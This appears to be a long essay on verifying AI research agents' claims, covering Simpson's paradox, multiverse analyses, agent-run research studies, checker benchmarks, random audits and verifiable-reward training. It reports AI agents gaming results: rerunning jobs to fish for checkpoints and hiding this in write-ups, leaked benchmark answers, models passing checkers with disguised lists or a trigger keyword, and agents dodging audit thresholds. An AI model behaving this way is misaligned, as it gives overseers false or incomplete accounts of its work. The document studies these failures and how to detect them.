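Suppose the payments behind the two failure rates look like this:

| | Domestic | Foreign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 76 of 9,500 failed (0.8%) | 44 of 500 failed (8.8%) | 120 of 10,000 failed (1.2%) |
| After the release | 36 of 6,000 failed (0.6%) | 304 of 4,000 failed (7.6%) | 340 of 10,000 failed (3.4%) |

The overall payment failure rate rose by 2.2 percentage points, even though it fell for both domestic and foreign payments. It rose only because foreign payments, which fail more often, grew from 5% to 40% of all payments. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

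An analyst who wants to compare like with like can apply the new failure rates to the old mix of payments:

0.95 × 0.6% + 0.05 × 7.6% = 0.95%.

That is 0.25 percentage points lower than the original 1.2%, so the release now seems to have helped. Both calculations are correct, and anyone who reruns them will get the same results.

Whether to adjust for the mix of domestic and foreign payments depends on why foreign payments grew. If a large foreign shop happened to sign up that month, the analyst should adjust for the mix, and a rollback would probably make things slightly worse. If the release opened the service to foreign cards, the new mix is one of the release's effects, and adjusting for it would hide what the company wants to measure. The table doesn't show why foreign payments grew, but someone in the sales department may know.

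The company could also run an experiment, randomly assigning half its customers to the old version and half to the new one for a week. Because the assignment is random, the difference in failure rates estimates the release's whole effect, including any change in the mix. The company would then rely on a procedure that others can inspect instead of an assumption about March, although the result would apply only to that week's customers and conditions.

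### Running every reasonable analysis

Suppose we must also decide whether a retry counts as a new failure and whether to include the first week after the release. With the choice about the mix, that makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses. An agent can run all eight in seconds and show the results side by side, which researchers call a *multiverse analysis*.

Suppose the four analyses that adjust for the mix show a fall and the other four show a rise. The split shows that the answer depends on whether to adjust for the mix, so the company knows to find out next why foreign payments grew. The split does not mean there is a 50% chance that the release did harm, because four of the eight analyses will become irrelevant once the company learns the reason. The agent could also change the count by adding three more ways to adjust for the mix, without adding any evidence.

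People also reach different conclusions from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams examined one question about immigration policy, and their estimates varied widely. Such studies take months or years to organise, so researchers rarely run them.

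Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents, using the referee data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American survey data on television news and political views. They fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree merely because they were measuring different things. Each agent cleaned the data, chose its method and stated whether the results supported the hypothesis. A language model then read the full record of each run and excluded runs with invalid methods or invented results.

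Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed this audit. Even among those, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as which other variables to include and whether to pool survey years.

The researchers also varied the agents' instructions. Some described the hypothesis as implausible, some as plausible, and the most extreme told the agent to hunt for a supporting result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme instructions than with the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. More than half of the runs with the most extreme instructions failed the audit, but the difference remained among the runs that passed.

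Few customers would ask for a biased analysis so openly, so the 66-point figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. Just describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect. The agents also ran on models from 2025. Still, a company that asks "Why is the March release failing?" has already suggested an answer, and Bertran and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the prompt along with the code and data.

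Agents can disagree even without such a nudge. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed between runs with the same prompt, data and settings, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. It tested one task on one dataset, and the models could not revise their code.

A multiverse analysis is only as complete as its list of choices. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions with a fixed list, and *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 decisions they recovered did not fit that list. At least one of those decisions changed the conclusion. "I ran every reasonable analysis" is therefore another claim that nothing was missed, and the agent can support it only by publishing its list and letting others add to it.

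### Submitting the best of many runs

An agent can also repeat one analysis until it gets a good result by chance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how this happened in InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train language models. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

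Neither agent came close to matching the published method's gain. Sol achieved at most 35% of that gain, or 15% after the researchers allowed for Sol's slower training and excluded gains from rerunning. Fable 5 reported an improvement that was not real.

Fable 5 and Sol both inflated their results by repeatedly running nearly identical training jobs. Both acknowledged in their working notes that this would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). In its final write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol didn't mention them in its own.

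Suppose a new method makes no difference, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 runs will still be about 1.9 points above the average, and an employee could trace that score to the right file even though the method had no effect.

Two simple checks would expose the selection. One is to count the runs independently. The other is to train the winning version several more times with new random seeds, because without the selection that version's average score should fall back to its true level. Owen and Bye think it is unclear how much the agents were deliberately cheating and how much they were confused, but both checks work in either case.

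### Correct numbers and wrong conclusions

The largest study of research agents so far is *A Society of AI Scientists* by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, which Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates to 19 November 2026. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that for twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat system, reviewed each other's work and produced 936 studies with code and data. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

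The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Other agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested. The agents were also willing to report failure. They reported support for the main hypothesis in only 22.6% of the studies, and negative results got as much credit and as many citations as positive ones.

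Interpretation was much worse, with 68% of 552 null-result abstracts presenting a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. Suppose the company runs its experiment with 2,000 payments on each version, and 24 fail on the old one (1.2%) and 32 on the new one (1.6%). The difference is 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +1.1. It is not significant, but the data are compatible with a release that nearly doubled the failure rate. An agent that writes "the release has no effect on failures" is therefore wrong, even though its calculations are correct.

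A program could catch this particular mistake if the company stated, before the experiment, the smallest change it cares about, such as 0.3 points either way. The agent would then be allowed to report "no important effect" only if the whole interval lies between −0.3 and +0.3, which the program can check with arithmetic. The company would still have to use its judgement about the business to choose the 0.3.

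Other errors are harder to catch with a rule. Some agents in the study plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it receives too many requests, and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The plotted values were real, but they measured the server's limits. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the human-written paper on the same subject, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Nguyen and an author of a second human-written paper reviewed the agents' attempts at the two topics, and both recommended rejection.

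*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale. A reviewer reran five papers by agents and reproduced the reported numbers in all of them, and the main criticisms concerned interpretation. One agent had planned control tests with scrambled data and written a rule for qualifying its result if the controls did as well as the real data. They did, but the abstract reported the improvement without the qualification. The agent corrected this after the review. Because the agent had written the rule before it saw the results, the reviewer could check the abstract against the rule instead of arguing about what counted as a fair summary.

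### Reading a paper and running its code

The agents in the large study founded their own journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about 4 cents each. Most of its referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

The referees' *recall*, the share of real errors that they found, was 69% (11 of 16). Their *precision*, the share of their objections that were right, was 52% (11 of 21). Precision was poor because the corrected drafts openly stated the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

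While the referees were offline, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Soon after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

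A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms rated major, 77 (49%) overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 rated minor (20%). Before the scripts were run, a reader would have had to rely on the referees' ratings to judge which criticisms were serious. Those ratings were somewhat informative, since major criticisms overturned the conclusion more than twice as often as minor ones, but about half of the major ones did not overturn it.

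For the payment report, a text-only criticism might be "The analysis ignores changes in the mix of payments." A script of the same criticism calculates the 0.95% figure, so the company can see at once that the sign changes. The script doesn't show whether the adjustment is appropriate. This approach also depends on having something to run. Most experiments in the study used fairly small language models that anyone can download, so a criticism was easy to test. Testing a criticism of a five-year medical trial might require another trial.

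The study's comparison with human research deserves some caution for the same reason. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. According to Maier, two Gemini models made that comparison from the text alone, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one of the 35 laboratories.

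### How far a model can act as checker

Language models have become much better at finding research errors that have a definite answer. From January to April 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott generated 1,000 economics papers that estimate the effects of public policies (*Verifying the Verifiers*, 2026). They could not have people review every paper, so they built CRED, a list of error types with a benchmark that measures how many known errors an automated checker detects.

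Eighteen months before the latest results, the first "reasoning" models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cheapest way to find half the errors also cost about 90 times less than it had a year earlier.

Sol's 99% recall applies to papers with a single known error. Recall falls when a paper contains several, which is probably more common in bad papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision only on an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high. Recall alone doesn't show how many of Sol's objections a person would have to dismiss, since a checker that objected to everything would have perfect recall. The checkers' confidence scores are too unreliable to use for deciding which papers can skip human review. The benchmark covers only the errors on its list, and its creators expect to revise that list.

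*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark for judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question without a definite answer. Ten safety researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale.

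Other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time, by the benchmark's estimate. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, give or take about 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly all the other models were indistinguishable from guessing, including some that do very well on programming.

Part of the gap comes from weaknesses that better prompts might fix. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. On 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that people and models both had too little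 information, since the researchers spent roughly ten minutes per proposal and the models could not search the web.

CRED's 99% measures how many errors were detected, whereas TASTE's 60% measures agreement with researchers who, before discussion, agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The two figures therefore don't show that models are excellent at one kind of checking and hopeless at the other. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them, and the only way to find out who was right would be to carry out both projects in a pair.

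A checker of policy papers can find a wrong standard error and point to the line, so another person can confirm it. When a model prefers one research proposal to another, it can give reasons, but nobody can confirm them by rerunning a calculation. Its answer may also be unstable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, from October 2026, reports that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts on the same question. Even on the easier task of scoring whether a source supports a claim, models often disagree with human assessors.

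### When the author and the checker share a mistake

High recall on a benchmark can also overstate how well a model would check another agent's work. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the errors it would not make itself and none of the errors it would make. If it shares the mistaken assumption behind half of the other agent's errors, it will catch only 45% of that agent's errors overall.

In the payment case, both agents might assume that the mix of payments is unrelated to the release, since software updates rarely bring in foreign customers. The checker would then approve the adjusted figure, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Maier reports shared blind spots among the 936 agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models. Torres describes a similar problem in a protein design competition, where one team used a separate agent as reviewer. The reviewer helped, but it shared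 the other agents' assumptions, so it could not guarantee a correct result.

Bertran and colleagues' audit may have had this problem too. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models that did the analyses. It excluded 18% of Sonnet's runs and between 26% and 48% of each other model's runs. Sonnet may have done better work, but the audit results don't show whether it did or whether the auditor was lenient towards familiar methods.

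Choosing a checker from another company should reduce the overlap, but it doesn't show which verdict is right when two checkers disagree. For example, two judges assessed the same 30 papers for integrity, and one passed 6 while the other passed 12. Giving the checker evidence that the author didn't have probably helps more. A weaker model with access to the sales contracts could find out why foreign payments grew, while the strongest model would have to guess if it had only the payment table.

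### How much judgement remains

Some of these results suggest that judgement is gradually turning into smaller questions that people or programs can check. "Is this criticism serious?" became a script in the agents' journal. "Is this null result meaningful?" becomes a comparison with a threshold, and "Did the release cause the rise?" becomes a randomised test. Within eighteen months, checkers went from missing most of the errors in policy papers to missing almost none. On this view, TASTE shows only that researchers haven't yet broken "Which proposal is better?" into questions like these.

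*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests agents on 20 real decisions in drug research and genomics. The agents received the records that existed at the time and had to say what to do next. Each answer was graded against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, and the best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that they had trouble seeing what mattered.

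One objection to checking conclusions against set criteria is that someone still has to judge which criteria to use. The criteria in LabBench come from what each laboratory decided, so an agent with a better idea could fail. Somebody also had to choose the error types in CRED, the smallest change that matters to the payment company, and which criticisms were worth writing a script for. Any of these choices could be unreasonable, and if they were checked against another list of criteria, someone would have to judge that list too.

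The first view fits the evidence better for mistakes in carrying out and interpreting an analysis, where checkers have improved fast and a calculation can often settle a disagreement. The second fits better for deciding which question to ask and what to care about, though even there an agent can narrow down what the reader has to decide.

Suppose the randomised test confirms that the release adds 220 failures per 10,000 payments, but also shows that it blocks 30 fraudulent payments that the old version would have let through. Then a rollback makes sense only if one fraud does less harm than about seven failed payments (220 ÷ 30 = 7.3). The company can check this figure if the agent attaches the data and calculation, but it still has to decide how many failed payments do as much harm as one fraud. It can't decide that from its own losses alone, because some of the harm falls on the people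 whose cards were stolen.

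## Costs, spot checks and gaming when checkable claims are required

If the payment company requires its agents to attach an artifact to every claim that can have one, making, storing and checking those files costs money. The agents may also start to write their reports differently, especially if their developer trains them on whether their claims pass the checks.

### Who pays for the checks

The customer pays for the artifacts because the agent makes them. The added cost of a query is tiny, since the agent had to write and run it anyway. Storing a query and a table of 20,000 payments is also cheap, but storing everything from the training of a large model is not. The company can delete the files once the period for checks is over and permanently keep a fingerprint of each one, although nobody can rerun anything from a fingerprint.

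Reruns are often the most expensive check, and the reader usually pays for them. SAI's median estimate for rerunning a machine learning paper is $8,900, which is more than most readers would spend. Expert judgement is expensive too, and scarce. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* covered only two topics because grading a paper took experts days.

When an agent supplies a good artifact, it takes on work the reader would otherwise have to do. For example, curl's maintainers can test a bug report in minutes instead of hours if it includes an input that causes the crash. Better software also makes some checks much faster. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sped up a program that splits an answer into claims and looks for web pages that support each one. They ran the steps in parallel, which cut the time per answer from two minutes to under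 five seconds.

### Checking every claim or a random few

Suppose the company's agents make 10,000 claims a month and 100 of them are false. A simple automatic check of every claim, such as comparing each number with its source file, might catch 60. A check that takes more work, such as rebuilding an analysis from the bank's own records, might catch every false claim it is used on. But if the company can run only 300 of these a month and picks the claims at random, it will find about three false ones.

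The cheap check is clearly better for removing errors, but the costly one is better for estimating how many remain, including errors that the cheap check can't detect. The company should therefore run the cheap check on every claim, correct the errors it finds, and then use the costly check on a random sample of the claims that passed.

If a share e of all claims is false, the chance that n random checks find no false claim is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on e is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

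e = 3/n.

If 300 random checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the share of false claims is about 1%. If 1% of the claims really were false, 300 random checks would find no errors only 4.9% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors. If one of the 300 checks finds an error, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

These figures assume that the costly check never misses an error. If it misses half of them, 300 clean checks only show that the error rate is below about 2%. The bound also applies only to the claims the company sampled from, so it may not hold for next month's reports if the provider has replaced the model. Even at a 1% error rate, 100 of 10,000 claims would be false, and one of them could be the claim that customer data is safe. The company should check every claim with stakes that high and sample the rest.

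### When a false claim does not pay

Random checks can also discourage false claims. Suppose a false claim is worth g to whoever makes it if nobody detects it. The chance of detection is p, and the penalty is L. The claim does not pay when

pL > (1 − p)g.

If the company checks 5% of claims, the penalty for a false claim that is caught (L) has to be more than 19 times the gain from one that isn't (g) to deter the agent. If it checks 50%, L only has to be more than g. Agents that make many false claims are easier to deter, because checking 5% of claims gives a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 false claims.

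The formula assumes the honest alternative earns nothing. If an agent gets credit for admitting it couldn't finish, a smaller penalty is enough. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, argues that penalising only detected cheating can favour concealed cheating, and that rewarding honest reports of impossible tasks can help.

For an AI system, L can be a negative reward during training, which makes the penalised behaviour less likely. After deployment, the company can stop using the agent, but this changes the model's later behaviour only if somebody trains it on the cases that were caught. For the provider, L can be a refund, damages or a lost contract. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that the law generally doesn't treat an agent as a person who can be liable for a breach, but the companies behind it may be liable. A legal penalty therefore has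 to fall on the provider, which can improve the training or stop selling the agent for that kind of work.

Raising the penalty does not fully make up for checking less often. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to get high scores from an imperfect scoring model. In some runs, random audits replaced the score with one from better scoring models and penalized the trained model if the original score had been much too high. The researchers varied the frequency of audits and adjusted the penalty so that frequency times penalty stayed constant. Frequent audits with small penalties worked better. Auditing 2% of answers with heavy penalties produced a model that judges preferred to its untrained version 67.2% of the time, hardly better than the 66.6% without audits. Part of the reason may be technical, since a few very large penalties can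 dominate training.

Larger penalties for false answers can also lead auditors to check less often. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that may give false answers and an auditor that earns a reward for catching them. At the model's equilibrium, doubling the difference between the solver's reward and its penalty halves how often the auditor checks, without changing how often the solver is honest. Real systems may never reach this equilibrium. A company can avoid the problem by fixing the rate of checks in advance and keeping to it even if the checks rarely find anything.

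If the agent can choose or predict the sample, p is zero for every false claim outside it, and the 3/n bound no longer holds. The company should therefore draw the sample at random after the agent has delivered the report and all its artifacts. If the agent can deliver artifacts after the draw, it can do careful work on only the chosen claims. Fixed rules such as "check every amount above $10,000" are also risky because an agent can stay just below the limit. Wang and colleagues found a slight sign of this when a fixed threshold triggered the audits, although it could have been chance.

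### Training on checked rewards

Developers increasingly train models with *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, in which a program decides what to reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of what happens when that program makes mistakes. The basic method has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same task.
2. A checker gives each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
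3. The training software compares each answer with the group's average. It makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing answers get +0.75 and the others −0.25. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores.) If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that task.

Training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, so the type of mistake the checker makes matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the flipped rewards. These errors were random, so the model couldn't learn to trigger them. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers with the keyword "python", which a model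 can learn to write, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked them to find a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes a checker that tests only whether each train is labelled correctly. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule. GPT-5-mini used such shortcuts 0 times at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest.

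Helff and colleagues then trained two identical models with different checkers. The model whose checker tested only the labels increasingly used the shortcut. The other checker renamed the trains before testing the rule, so a list of the old names failed, and the model trained with it hardly ever used the shortcut. This comparison is better evidence about the cause of the shortcut than the results for finished models, because those models differ in many other ways.

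A developer who watches only the reward may not notice the problem, because the reward can rise while correctness falls (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026). *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured both reward and correctness on tasks where an exact checker was available. Training on a checker that accepted too much lowered the true reward in every replication run, though not always significantly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking the checker with unusual inputs before training starts, which takes less effort than finding its faults in a finished model.

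### Drift towards trivial claims

An agent can also pass every check honestly by making claims that are true but useless. Instead of explaining why payments fail, it could report that the table has 20,000 rows and that the release came out in March, and provide a valid artifact for each claim.

In research on factual answers, Chen and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for the share of its claims that are true writes short answers, since a single correct fact scores 100%. Adding a reward for detail can encourage padding. In early experiments, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

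They therefore rewarded truth, detail and relevance together, with a language model judging relevance. On six tests, the share of true claims rose by an average of 23 percentage points and the number of true claims by 23%. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce these gains and found irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies their version wrote. They used only a tenth of the original training, so their results aren't strong evidence against the method, but they show that padding is hard to eliminate.

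Rewards can also encourage claims that nobody can check. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a Python function is correct. A model that answers "buggy" can attach a witness, an input on which the function fails, and earns r if a program confirms it. No test can confirm the answer "correct", so that answer earns b without a check. If a model's witnesses work with probability p, answering honestly about a buggy function should earn more on average than calling it correct when pr > b. For example, if p is 0.7 and r is 1, b has to be below 0.7.

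This prediction held up fairly well in seven settings, including code, logic and arithmetic. In six settings, all models trained far enough below the threshold ended up giving the unchecked answer nearly every time, and no model trained above it did so in any setting. But rewarding witnesses too much also did harm. When pr was three times b, two code models called about half of the correct functions buggy.

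A company can limit both kinds of drift by fixing the required claims before the work starts. The list might include how much the failure rate rose, what caused the rise, whether the patch fixes it and what the agent did not examine. The agent must answer every item, though it may answer "undetermined", and it gets no credit for extra claims. Too much credit for "undetermined" would encourage the agent to give up, and too little would encourage it to bluff.

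The list can't cover what the company doesn't know to ask about. Nobody asked about the parser crash in sentence (d), so agents should still be free to add such findings. A person should also read a random sample of whole reports and judge whether they were useful, because checking individual claims can't show that.

### Are checkable and open-ended tasks drifting apart?

If developers train mostly on tasks that a program can score, models should improve fastest on those tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research cover only verifiable tasks.

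Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which all three took part. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model credits to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. It completed all the engineering without help, but the human authors scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6. AI reviewers had warned it about many of the same problems while it worked, and it mostly responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all these failures on one of the topics. The agents' poor results on Epoch AI's InnovationEval are further evidence.

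Two AI systems, AI Scientist-v2 and Zochi, wrote papers that met the acceptance standard at academic venues in 2025, which is evidence against a wide gap. However, people helped prepare Zochi's paper, and a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended tasks and rewarded them for covering a list of points that a good answer should contain. The models padded their answers, which beat the original model's in 10.6% of comparisons on a set of medical questions. When the reward also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the win rate was 68.0%. Partial checks can therefore improve open-ended work if developers choose them well.

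There is fairly good evidence that a gap exists but only weak evidence that it is growing, because showing growth would require testing both kinds of task repeatedly with the same methods. The researchers plan to repeat their open-ended tests on newer models. The boundary between the two kinds of task also moves, as it did when checkers became able to find errors in policy papers.

### Does checking only move trust elsewhere?

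A sceptic could argue that all these checks achieve nothing:

1. Every check relies on a trusted base.
2. The check does not examine its own trusted base.
3. A second check could examine that base, but it would have an unexamined base of its own, so something always remains unchecked.
4. Relying on something unchecked is no better than relying on the agent's word.
5. Checking therefore gains nothing.

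Premises 1 to 3 are true, but premise 4 is false because some unchecked things are much more reliable than others. Suppose 10% of an agent's claims are false, and a checker accepts every true claim and 1% of the false ones. Then only about 0.1% of the claims it accepts are false. The reader still has to trust the checker, but is about a hundred times less likely to accept a false claim.

It also helps if the parts that people must trust are small, public and reused. Ciliberto and colleagues extend proof-carrying code to agents, so that each action needs a proof that it complies with a written contract. The parties have to trust the small program that checks the proofs, the open software around it and the descriptions of the agent's tools. None of these depends on which agent does the work, so experts can examine them once and everyone can use them with any agent. Experts can't examine a hidden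 agent in this way, and its provider may soon replace it.

This reply works less well when the base contains something as opaque as the agent. In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, an agent books a family's holiday and may choose only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a language model that both parties have agreed on, and they are treated as true. The software blocks any hotel without a sufficient rating, but if the model gives a terrible hotel an 8, the booking goes through with a valid proof. A bad booking can also go through with a valid proof if the contract leaves out something the family cares about.

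The reply fails completely when the agent supplies part of the base, such as an invented transaction table.

The calculation with 10% and 1% also assumes that the agent's false claims are not concentrated where the checker is weak. Training against a checker can concentrate them there, as it did with the keyword "python", and then most of them may pass. A public and widely used checker is riskier because a single fault can let through false claims from many agents. Outsiders can find and report its faults more easily, but only if someone competent looks, as researchers did with LEDA's checkers.
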